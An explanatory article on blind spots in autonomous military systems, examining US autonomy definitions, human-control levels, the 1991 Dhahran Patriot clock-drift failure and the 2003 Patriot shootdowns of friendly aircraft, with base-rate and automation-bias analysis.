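# Blind spots and unintended consequences of autonomous military systems

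## What autonomous military systems do and what a blind spot is

An autonomous system is a machine that, once started, senses its surroundings and chooses actions to carry out a task without a person directing each step. Armed forces use such machines to shoot down missiles, hunt for mines, move supplies and pick out possible targets in surveillance images. The Pentagon has more than 300 projects under way involving artificial intelligence, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (KJZZ, 2026), a radio station's account of a congressional audit. Vincent (2026) reported on plans for a new American command for autonomous warfare in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

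Every autonomous military system depends on assumptions about the conditions it operates in, such as who is nearby, what the crew knows, how long the equipment has been running, and what other machines will do. If one of these assumptions is false and nobody has noticed, the system can work exactly as designed and still kill the wrong people.

An autonomous military system senses, classifies, decides and acts in a repeating loop. In an anti-aircraft missile battery, for example, the radar detects an object, and software classifies it by its speed, height and heading as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or something else. Rules written long beforehand determine whether an object of that class on that course counts as a target. If it does, the launcher fires, and the loop starts again with another radar scan. An early mistake carries through to the later steps, so if the software classifies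 a friendly jet as a missile, the battery can shoot it down even when every later step works correctly.

Decision-support systems are programs that recommend or rank targets while a person formally decides. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, borrows a Pentagon distinction between autonomy "in motion" (robots and vehicles) and autonomy "at rest" (planning and advisory programs). The paper warns that definitions centred on the launched weapon may miss failures in decision-support systems, which can influence the choice of target before launch.

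### Levels of human control

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) classifies systems by what a person can still do once the machine is running. Paul Scharre led the Pentagon group that drafted the first American directive on autonomous weapons, in 2012, and later annotated its successor in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023).

In semi-autonomous operation, the machine performs a task, then waits for a person's approval before continuing. Engineers call this having a human "in the loop". In supervised operation, the machine keeps going unless a person stops it, so the human is "on the loop". In fully autonomous operation, the person cannot watch the machine and correct it in time, perhaps because it is out of radio contact, so the human is "out of the loop".

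These levels describe a person's role in controlling a machine and have little to do with how sophisticated the machine is. A mine is crude but fully autonomous. Scharre gives the example of a household thermostat, which is fully autonomous while its owner is out but becomes a supervised system once the owner can check and change it from a phone.

Safety depends on how soon a person corrects a failure after it starts. A person can be nominally in control of a system and still take a long time to correct it. Scharre writes that a steering wheel in a self-driving car gives "merely the illusion of control" when the car is moving fast in dense traffic and the driver is inattentive.

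### The American definition

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the only change from the 2012 definition was the removal of "human" before "operator", though the directive defines an operator as a person. The definition includes supervised weapons, which an operator can override, because they can fire without any action by the operator.

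A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. Under the directive, a particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A soldier who marks three vehicles on a road and fires a missile at them is therefore using a semi-autonomous weapon, while a drone sent to destroy any tank of a given type in a valley is an autonomous weapon.

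The line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons is not always clear. The Future of Life Institute quotes the researcher Heather Roff asking whether "select" means anything more than "detect". The directive, for example, counts homing missiles that find their target only after launch as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics maximize the chance that only the chosen target is in view when the seeker switches on. The missile's classification therefore depends partly on its surroundings, such as how empty the sky or road is.

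The directive does not ban any type of weapon. Lawfare, a legal-analysis site, explained that it sets out which systems need an extra review by senior officials. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", but the directive does not require a person to approve each shot. Supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attack are exempt from the senior review, provided they fire at objects and not at people. Such weapons include the guns that warships have carried since around 1980, which can track and fire at incoming missiles automatically, and the American Patriot air-defence system, which already had an automatic firing mode when it went to Iraq in 2003.

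These definitions date from January 2023 and may change. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain of software from detection to strike as a weapon system. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours a smaller revision, but also starts from the complaint that nobody can agree on what the term means.

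### What counts as a blind spot

Designers build and test a machine for an operating envelope, which is a stated range of conditions such as weather, terrain, load, running time, crew and radio links. A blind spot is a condition that matters to safe or correct behaviour but that the system, its crew or its testers do not represent or check. It may lie outside the envelope, when nobody notices that the machine has left it, or well inside, when nobody thought to write the condition down.

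Scharre gives a clear example from a retired Air Force general. When eight F-22 fighters crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific, all their onboard computer systems shut down, and the pilots nearly lost the aircraft. Everyone involved knew the date line existed, but no test had shown what the software would do there.

The directive's glossary has a much wider term, "failure", which takes in human error, malfunctions, coding mistakes, jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". That breadth suits a policy meant to reduce harm from any cause. Anyone looking for causes needs finer distinctions, because the remedies differ:

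- A broken part no longer meets its specification, and a sound spare cures the trouble. Replacing every computer in those F-22s with an identical new one would have changed nothing.
- An enemy attack has an author who wants the harm. Attackers do exploit blind spots, though. Scharre uses "behavioral hacking" for tricking a machine through its own predictable habits.
- An accepted risk is one that somebody has looked at and decided to bear. The directive allows for this openly: minimising failure means bringing unintended attacks down to "acceptable levels" while still completing the mission. Nobody ever made such a decision about a blind spot.

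The same hazard can be an accepted risk for a system's designers and a blind spot for the launcher crew, because the crew may not know what the designers know. Lists of known risks also omit hazards that nobody has foreseen, and monitoring systems in the field is one of the few ways to discover them. The congressional auditors surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, and six said that their teams had identified risks in operational use, KJZZ reported. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, which may be partly because some of the projects were at an early stage.

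Blind spots fall into five kinds according to where the unchecked condition lies. Each has an invented example here.

| Kind | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Sensing and data | A drone that learned to recognise trucks from summer footage takes snow-covered trucks for boulders. |
| Crew | A new operator expects a sentry gun to ask before firing, because the older model did. |
| Bystanders and other forces | A patrol robot gives way to soldiers on foot and has no rule for children who chase it. |
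| Supply and upkeep | A driverless truck brakes at distances that suit new tyres, and the depot has only worn ones. |
| Connections between systems | One aircraft reports its height above sea level, and another reads the number as height above ground. |

In the table, what researchers call distribution shift fits under sensing and data. It is a difference between the data a system was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what it does not report, fits under the crew.

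### Whether careful organisations can prevent such accidents

The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are normal in systems with both complex interactions and tight coupling, in the sense that they may be rare but nobody can rule them out. A system has complex interactions when its parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see. It has tight coupling when there is no slack between the parts, so a change in one immediately forces a change in the next. Complex interactions make a failure hard to understand, and tight coupling leaves operators too little time to work it out.

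His textbook case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which Scharre retells. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had left a valve in their line closed, and a repair tag for other equipment covered the light that would have shown this. The reactor overheated and shut itself down. A relief valve then opened to release pressure and stuck open, and its indicator light failed as well. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and twenty minutes to find the stuck one. Each fault was trivial and had a known remedy, but nobody had foreseen the combination.

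Scharre also argues that small risks accumulate with repeated use, even in simple systems. If each encounter between a weapon and a friendly aircraft carries a small chance $p$ of a wrongful shot, and the encounters are independent, the chance of at least one such shot in $n$ encounters is $1-(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is one in a million, that chance is about 63 per cent after a million encounters and about 95 per cent after three million. Software errors make it hard to reduce $p$ to zero. Scharre cites estimates of 0.1 to 0.5 errors per thousand lines of code after rigorous testing. At that rate the F-35 fighter, which has over 20 million lines, would carry between 2,000 and 10,000 errors, most of them presumably harmless.

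Proponents of high-reliability theory are more optimistic. They point to aircraft carrier crews, air traffic controllers and nuclear plant staff, who handle dangerous technology every day with fewer accidents than expected. They credit organisation: leaders who put safety first, backup equipment, junior staff with authority to act on a surprise, constant drills, and honest study of mistakes. In software, NASA eliminated all known errors in the space shuttle's code by assigning teams of engineers to it. Scharre notes that this code had only about 500,000 lines and thinks the method would be unworkable for millions.

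UNIDIR uses a table by the political scientist Scott Sagan to compare the two theories, which conflict on nearly every remedy. In one theory, backup equipment makes a reliable system out of unreliable parts, while in the other it adds hidden interactions and encourages people to take risks. Drills prepare a crew, but only for events that someone has imagined. A complex system needs decisions made on the spot, while a tightly coupled one needs central control, and an organisation cannot fully have both. Organisations can learn from accidents only where people report them truthfully.

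Neither theory is easy to test. Perrow's does not specify how often accidents should happen, so ten years without one are not evidence against it, and the evidence for high-reliability theory comes from organisations that practise the same hazardous work daily. That evidence transfers poorly to autonomous weapons. The safeguards in those organisations consist largely of alert people close to the equipment, and UNIDIR doubts that a "culture of reliability" among operators can make a machine safe enough when it works mostly out of their sight. Armed forces also have aims that compete with safety. For example, a commander who wants surprise may choose radio silence over a link that would let an operator stop a weapon acting in unintended ways.

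### Repeated errors and the person in the team

Scharre's central argument is that the harm from an error that gets through depends on how much the weapon can do before somebody stops it. He compares two real and two hypothetical weapons that home in on enemy radars, and supposes that all four have the same faulty seeker, which mistakes friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

| Weapon | Who picks the target | Possible harm before a person can react |
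|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | A person, before launch | One wrong hit near the aim point, in a flight of about four and a half minutes |
| Semi-autonomous drone (hypothetical) | A person, for each strike | One wrong hit, after which the operator can refuse further strikes |
| Harpy loitering munition | The munition | One wrong hit anywhere in a wide search area, over more than two and a half hours |
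| Fully autonomous drone (hypothetical) | The drone | Wrong hits until its missiles run out, over perhaps 8 to 24 hours |

A software flaw in one autonomous weapon is probably present in every identical copy. Scharre concedes that people also make mistakes, and that an autonomous weapon might well fail less often than one under human control. But a fleet of machines can all make the same mistake on the same day, which thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to do.

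The comparison is persuasive about the size of the worst case, but its assumption that human errors are independent is weaker. Crews with the same training and the same display may well make the same mistakes, and a person who approves whatever the screen proposes adds little independent judgment.

UNIDIR uses this point to criticise the popular remedy of human-machine teams, which are meant to combine the machine's speed with a person's judgement. Adding automation usually changes the human's task, often into the harder one of supervising an opaque system. UNIDIR takes from the engineer David Woods three conditions under which automation surprises its users: the machine acts without an instruction immediately beforehand, users don't fully understand how it works, and it gives them weak feedback. A weapon out of radio contact meets the first and third conditions by design. UNIDIR also argues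 that holding the operator responsible does little good if nobody could have understood the machine in time, because this makes the operator a scapegoat without fixing the cause.

People have caught such errors. In the best-known case, on 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American nuclear missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that a real first strike would involve more than five missiles, and he reported a malfunction. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. Petrov had minutes to think, and he knew something about war that the warning system could not represent. A supervisor with only seconds, and no information beyond the machine's display, is much less able to catch such an error.

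Scharre still prefers human-machine teams where possible, because a person who cannot prevent the first wrong shot may prevent later ones. UNIDIR does not dispute that people are useful in this role, but holds that they are insufficient on their own and that governments must also limit where and how such weapons may operate.

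## The Patriot battery at Dhahran, 1991

At 8:32 p.m. on 25 February 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a warehouse that the U.S. Army was using as a barracks in a suburb of Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The explosion and fire killed 28 American soldiers and injured about 100. No other attack of the war caused as many American casualties. According to *Iraq's Use of Scuds During Operation Desert Storm*, a Department of Defense paper, two Patriot air-defence batteries were in range. One was out of service, and the other, Alpha Battery, was switched on but did not fire.

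The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published the fullest account of the failure in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992). GAO found that Alpha Battery's computer had searched for the missile in the wrong part of the sky, although no component had broken. The computer had been running for over 100 hours, and one of its time calculations became less accurate the longer it ran.

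### How the radar follows a missile

A Patriot battery has one radar, up to eight launchers and a control van. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that two lieutenants and a sergeant were monitoring the system in the control room when a battery in Saudi Arabia engaged a Scud in January 1991. They depended on the weapons control computer, a 1970s design, to show them what the radar had found.

The radar first searches its whole beam. When it detects an object that resembles a Scud, the computer uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict the area where it should next appear, called the range gate. The computer then processes only echoes from inside the gate, so it doesn't have to sort through everything else in the sky. If the object appears in the gate, the computer confirms it as a Scud and keeps tracking it. If the gate is empty, the computer has no track and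 the battery has no target.

The system makes the prediction by multiplying speed by elapsed time, so a timing error moves the gate. For a missile travelling at two kilometres a second, an error of a tenth of a second moves the gate by 200 metres.

### The clock error

The computer counted the time since start-up in whole tenths of a second and multiplied the count by 0.1 to convert it to seconds. In binary, 0.1 has no exact form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. It is written 0.000110011001100..., with the pattern repeating forever. The computer's registers held only 24 bits, so the software cut the pattern off. *Fundamentals of Computing* (2024) gives the stored value as 0.00011001100110011001100, which is too small by about 0.000000095.

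Those 23 digits after the point equal $0.1 \times (1 - 2^{-20})$, so every converted time came out about one part in a million too short. An hour contains 36,000 tenths of a second. After $h$ hours of running, the error in seconds is therefore

$$e(h) = 36{,}000\,h \times 0.1 \times 2^{-20} \approx 0.00343\,h$$

After 100 hours, the count is 3.6 million and the error is 0.3433 seconds. The formula matches every clock error in GAO's table to four decimal places.

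| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) | Shift as a share of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 | 180% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

The first three columns are GAO's. The last assumes that the shift grows in proportion to running time, based on an Israeli measurement of 20 per cent after eight hours. Army officials told GAO that a Patriot can't track a Scud once the shift reaches 50 per cent, because the target is then outside the gate. At the Israeli rate, that happens after $8 \times 50/20 = 20$ hours, and Alpha Battery had been running for 100, five times as long.

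GAO's figures for the Scud's speed are inconsistent. The distances in the table imply about 2,000 metres a second, but the report's text gives 3,750 miles per hour, or about 1,680 metres a second. At the lower speed, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres. *The Patriot Air Defense System*, an appendix to an Army history of the war, puts a descending Scud at about six times the speed of sound, which agrees better with the higher figure. The 20-hour limit doesn't depend on the missile's speed because it comes from the Israeli percentage.

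*Understanding and Fixing Complex Faults in Embedded Cyberphysical Systems* (2021) classifies this fault as an "aging-related bug", one that worsens the longer the system runs. A short trial can't reveal such a fault, because the system works properly for hours after every start.

### Why the errors did not cancel out

The derivation doesn't explain why the clock error affected tracking. To predict where a missile will be, the computer needs the time between two radar pulses, not the total time the battery has been running. If the software converts both pulse times with the same slightly short value of 0.1, both come out too small by almost the same amount, and subtracting one from the other removes nearly all of the error.

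A few months after GAO reported, the computer scientist Robert Skeel identified the cause of the timing error. When the Army sent Patriots to the Gulf, programmers modified the software several times to cope with fast ballistic missiles. One change added a routine to convert clock time more accurately. According to Skeel's *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992), the program needed this routine in about half a dozen places, but the programmers did not insert it in all of them. As a result, the computer subtracted a time converted the old way from one converted the new way.

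Suppose two pulses are one second apart, the first at exactly 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds. The old conversion gives 359,999.6567 and 360,000.6567 seconds, and the difference is one second to within a millionth. If the software converts only the second pulse's time accurately, the difference becomes 360,001 minus 359,999.6567, or 1.3433 seconds. The computer then overestimates the Scud's flight time by a third of a second and places the gate more than half a kilometre too far along the missile's path.

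On this account, the truncated value of 0.1 had been in the program for about 20 years and did little harm until someone improved only part of the code. GAO did not mention the partly installed routine, and Skeel did not name the people who told him about it. But some such mismatch must have existed, because a uniform error of one part in a million could not have moved the range gate by hundreds of metres.

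### Built for short runs

The Army had designed the Patriot for Europe, to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. Batteries there would move often to avoid detection and operate for only a few hours at each site. After four hours, the clock error causes a shift of about nine metres for a target flying at twice the speed of sound.

In Saudi Arabia both conditions changed. Scuds flew more than twice as fast as the aircraft the Patriot was originally designed to intercept, and the batteries stood in permanent positions guarding airfields, ports and cities. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) reports that nobody had rigorously validated the software for such long runs. Running time was part of the Patriot's operating envelope only because the Army expected to keep moving the batteries in a European war, and when they stopped moving, no one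 checked what else had depended on that movement. Of the five kinds of blind spot, this one belongs mainly to supply and upkeep.

The crews' routine also hid the fault. They usually shut their computers off briefly after several hours, according to Army documents obtained by the Associated Press and described in the Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991). Each shutdown reset the clock to zero, but the crews didn't know that the Patriot's accuracy depended on these resets, so they had no reason to worry when they missed one.

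The Americans had little data from which they could have detected the drift. The Patriot had no built-in recorder. Portable recorders existed, but American commanders declined to use them because they feared the recorders would shut the system down unexpectedly. Israeli commanders did use them and passed the recordings to the U.S. Army.

### The warning and the corrected software

The Patriot Project Office in Huntsville, Alabama, which maintained the software, received the Israeli data on 11 February, two weeks before the attack. Officials there confirmed some loss of accuracy but believed the Israeli case was atypical, because they assumed that other users didn't run their systems for eight hours or more at a time. They wrote a correction and released it in a new version of the software on 16 February. They did not use the data to work out how long a Patriot could run before it became useless,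 although simple arithmetic would have given them the 20-hour limit.

On 21 February the office sent users a message warning that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and that a software change was on its way. The message didn't specify a number of hours, so crews couldn't tell from it whether 10 hours was very long, or 50. Officials later told GAO that they had seen no need for more detailed guidance because they presumed no one would run a battery long enough to lose a target.

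The Associated Press instead reported that technicians sent no alert bulletins to operators in the field because they regarded the problem as minor. GAO's report is later and drew on interviews with the officials responsible, so the message probably did go out. In neither account did anyone tell the crews when to restart. The Army's Patriot program office explained the low priority in a report by saying that "no prior related tracking problems had been seen", but this is weak reassurance because the Army had chosen not to record its batteries' performance.

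The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, ten days after its release and one day after the attack. Officials attributed the delay to the time needed to arrange air and ground transport in wartime. According to the Army documents in The Seattle Times, the tape carrying the software had reached Saudi Arabia on 24 February, but nobody installed it in Alpha Battery's computer until after the attack. Both dates can be right if the tape took two days to get from its point of arrival in the country to the battery. The Army modified the Patriot's software six times during the conflict, and crews had to shut their batteries down for at least one to two hours to install each update.

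The Army could have protected Alpha Battery with new software or with an instruction to restart the system every few hours. It relied on the software, which was slower because it had to travel by aircraft and truck, and the battery had to stop operating to receive it. The restart instruction could have gone out in the message of 21 February.

### What a restart would have done

Restarting a Patriot took 60 to 90 seconds and set its clock to zero, which removed the error. A restart every 12 hours would have kept the shift below about 30 per cent of the gate. Even one restart on the morning of the 25th would have left the battery within its 20-hour limit when the Scud arrived. In a memo that June, Lieutenant General Ellis Parker, the Army Staff director, acknowledged that rebooting would have made the faulty calculation less likely.

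Nobody ordered a restart because nobody with the battery knew it was needed. A restart would also have left the airfield without cover for a minute or more, and the other battery in range was out of action on the evening of the attack. A commander would accept that gap with little hesitation to correct the drift, but one who doesn't know about the drift has every reason to leave the computer running.

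The crew also had few chances to notice the problem. If Alpha Battery had been running for 100 hours, its clock had started by about 4:30 p.m. on 21 February and passed the 20-hour mark around midday on the 22nd. The battery was then probably unable to track a Scud for more than three days. The Department of Defense lists only one attack on Dhahran in that period before the fatal one. Iraq fired two missiles on 23 February, but one flew on a course that threatened nothing and the other broke up in flight.

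By the time anyone could see the failure, it was too late to correct it. Major Larry Hollars, who commanded the battalion that included Alpha Battery, was watching a monitor in an underground bunker as the Scud came within about 20 miles of the air base, and he saw that Alpha's radar was not tracking it. At the speed GAO gives, the missile would cover that distance in about 20 seconds, and a restart took at least three times as long.

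### How certain the explanation is

At a press briefing on 27 February, officials first attributed the failure to the warehouse's location and the path of debris from a disintegrating Scud. In April, a senior officer said that the missile had been tumbling and was therefore outside the limits for an attack. The software explanation became public in May, when Army investigators described it to the New York Times, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. The investigators said the software fault was the most likely cause, but that the exact cause would never be known for certain.

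That caution is fair without a recording from Alpha Battery, but the evidence for the clock error is still strong. GAO's staff read the relevant parts of the program and checked the Army's correction by repeating the key calculations. The error they found is large enough by itself to explain an empty range gate after 100 hours.

The clock error kept Alpha Battery from firing, but it is uncertain whether a working battery would have saved the 28 soldiers, because its chance of intercepting the Scud is still disputed. During the war, President Bush claimed 41 interceptions out of 42. In April 1992 the Army estimated that Patriots had destroyed roughly 70 per cent of their Scud targets in Saudi Arabia and about 40 per cent in Israel, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed*. Critics thought that even the Army's figures were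 too high.

After the war, the Army ran an endurance test to check that long running times caused no other problems. Long running time caused the Dhahran battery's failure to fire, but not the 2003 incidents in which Patriot batteries in Iraq hit friendly aircraft.

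## Patriot batteries and friendly aircraft in Iraq, 2003

When the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003, they deployed about 60 Patriot batteries to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the U.S. secretary of defense, the batteries had no assigned role against aircraft. They could still fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. Between 23 March and 2 April, Patriot batteries misidentified two friendly jets as missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. This error was the opposite of the one at Dhahran in 1991, when a battery failed to fire at an incoming missile. Also between those dates, an American pilot attacked a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to him.

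### The Tornado over Kuwait

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning to Ali Al Salem Air Base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The second, ZG710, had just begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet when a Patriot missile hit it, killing both crew, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. An RAF Board of Inquiry examined the wreckage, the flight recorder and statements from British and American witnesses. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises its findings.

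The battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their radar picked up the Tornado. Patriot software classifies a track by its flight profile and other characteristics, including whether the object answers an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio signal to which a friendly aircraft's transponder replies with a code. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they were based on the many types available worldwide. The descending jet met these criteria, and a symbol on the crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery.

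The Board thought that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. With tighter criteria, however, a battery may miss a missile that nobody knew Iraq had. The risk from broad criteria depends on how many friendly aircraft are flying and could be mistaken for missiles.

An IFF reply would have prevented the classification, but ZG710 sent none. Coalition aircraft used an encrypted code, Mode 4, and an unencrypted one, Mode 1. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working but got no reply, and nobody had loaded the battery's Mode 1 codes.

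The Board concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply. Ground crew had tested Mode 4 before the engines started, and an RAF missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft reported no problem. Yet the Board found no firm evidence that ZG710 answered any query during the mission. The navigator checked his IFF switches at the right times, but some power failures produced no warning in the cockpit. Crews had procedures for returning without IFF, but they could follow them only if they knew that theirs had failed.

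The Board also counted the missing Mode 1 codes as a contributory factor. The codes could have helped only if the fault was confined to Mode 4. If the power failure disabled the whole transponder, it would not have replied to a Mode 1 query either.

The Board believed that the battery's isolation might have made the missing Mode 1 codes harder to obtain. Its communications suite was still in transit from the United States, so the crew reached battalion headquarters by radio relay through a neighbouring battery that had proper voice and data links. This also left the crew without a full picture of the airspace. With that picture, they would have been more likely to recognise the track as a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder. A supply delay had weakened the battery's links to other systems, but the rules still allowed it to fire in self-defence. The Board used "autonomously" to describe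 the battery's separation from headquarters, not its level of automation.

The crew had about a minute to decide. FlightGlobal, an aviation news site, reported that the operators were newly trained and monitoring up to 50 tracks, and that the battery had intercepted an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had concentrated on generic threats and given little attention to the missiles Iraq had or to recognising false alarms. The Board found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

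U.S. Central Command, which ran the war, investigated separately. It attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules without negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The RAF Board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but listed those rules among eight contributory factors because they were not robust enough to protect friendly aircraft. Another factor was the route. ZG710 flew at the published speed and height for its return, but it might have taken a different path if the planners had considered the Patriot batteries' locations and range.

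After reviewing the findings, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft complete an IFF check with a control authority after take-off and that engineers modify the Tornado so that any IFF failure triggers a cockpit warning.

### The F-16 and the F/A-18

On 24 March, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired a HARM anti-radiation missile, which damaged the battery's radar, according to a Central Command statement in Fox News' *F-16 fires on Patriot missile battery*. Nobody was hurt. The Defense Science Board reported that the pilot's side had mistaken the battery for an enemy missile system. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* described the radar lock as preparation for a launch. If so, the pilot may have saved his own life by firing.

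A Patriot has two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each engagement, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) reports that after the loss of the Tornado and before the F/A-18 incident, commanders kept batteries in automatic mode but had them put their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s and took part in the laboratory's study of the 2003 shootdowns.

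On 2 April, two Navy F/A-18s were flying back to the carrier Kitty Hawk from the area around Karbala. In Hawley's account, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted the batteries to prepare, but because they were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor switched on its seeker to find the ballistic missile. With no missile there, the seeker found the F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White, who died.

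Central Command's investigation reported a different sequence of events, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). One battery mistook the jet for a missile and told the command centre, which designated the jet's flight path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and judged that the supposed missile was aimed at it. The two reports made everyone more confident in the identification, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Central Command did not explain how operators had mistaken a jet for a faster missile. A later Center for Naval Analyses study, cited in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, found that the operator had approved the system's recommendation to fire without independently examining the information he had.

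The accounts differ on whether anyone at the command post meant to fire. Hawley knew the system and the people well, but he published his version almost 14 years later. Central Command's summary was written sooner after the event, but it doesn't explain the main mistake. The Defense Science Board cautioned that investigators often had too little data to establish the exact causes of these incidents.

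If Hawley is right, the extra safeguard created a blind spot because it turned an order to prepare into an order to fire. In Central Command's account, the operators gave the second report too much weight. Identical batteries can share an error, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated sources.

### Why most alarms can be false

Very few Iraqi aircraft flew during the invasion. Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon testing director quoted in *Patriot plane postmortem* (2003), said that any aircraft over Iraq was almost by definition American or British. The Defense Science Board counted 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days and nine ballistic missiles that Patriots engaged, a ratio of more than 4,000 to 1.

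At such ratios, even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that the software detects 95 per cent of hostile missiles and mistakes only 0.1 per cent of friendly flights for missiles. These two rates are invented for illustration. For every hostile missile there are 4,000 friendly flights, which produce $4{,}000 \times 0.001 = 4$ false alarms on average, while the missile itself produces 0.95 of a true one. The share of alarms that are real is therefore

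$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 4} \approx 0.19$$

Only about one alarm in five is real, although the software is right about 999 friendly flights in every 1,000. The same software performs very differently in other wars:

| Friendly flights per hostile missile | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 49% |
| 4,000 | 19% |

A crew that fires at every alarm will almost always be right in the conditions of the top row. The Defense Science Board concluded that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks of that sort but was a poor fit for the conditions in Iraq. Its alarms became untrustworthy because the traffic overhead changed, which could happen without any change to the software.

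Iraq also fired six missiles that Patriot batteries did not engage because the missiles were going to land harmlessly, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. Including them lowers the ratio to about 2,700 and raises the share of real alarms to about one in four. The calculation also treats each flight as one chance of a mistake, but some aircraft never came near a battery and others passed several. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times.

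Actual firings were more accurate than the alarms in this example. Hawley counts 11 engagements, two of which hit friendly aircraft, so about four in five were correct. Two wrongful shootdowns in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000, but that rate excludes false alarms that ended without a launch. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes the air-power analyst Benjamin Lambeth on pilots who dropped chaff, manoeuvred hard and radioed for help to make Patriot radars break their lock.

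If an independent check by IFF cleared nine in ten of the aircraft that the software had mistaken for missiles, the four false alarms would fall to 0.4, and about 70 per cent of the remaining alarms would be real. Without such a check, 95 per cent of the alarms would be real only if the software mistook no more than about one friendly flight in 80,000 for a missile. But the Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had been determined enough to fix it. The Board also recommended safe return corridors for aircraft, which do not depend on a working transponder.

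### Automation bias and loss of vigilance

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two main forms of automation bias. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine, as the Patriot crews did.

Operators can lose vigilance even when they do not trust the machine. In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, the home of Army air defence, asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could be vigilant at the right moment in a job he described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks it is unrealistic to expect sustained vigilance. Automation gives operators less to do from moment to moment but more indicators to monitor. When something abnormal happens, they are slower to notice it and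 need time to understand the situation before they can act, which leaves a crew with one minute to judge a track even less time to do so.

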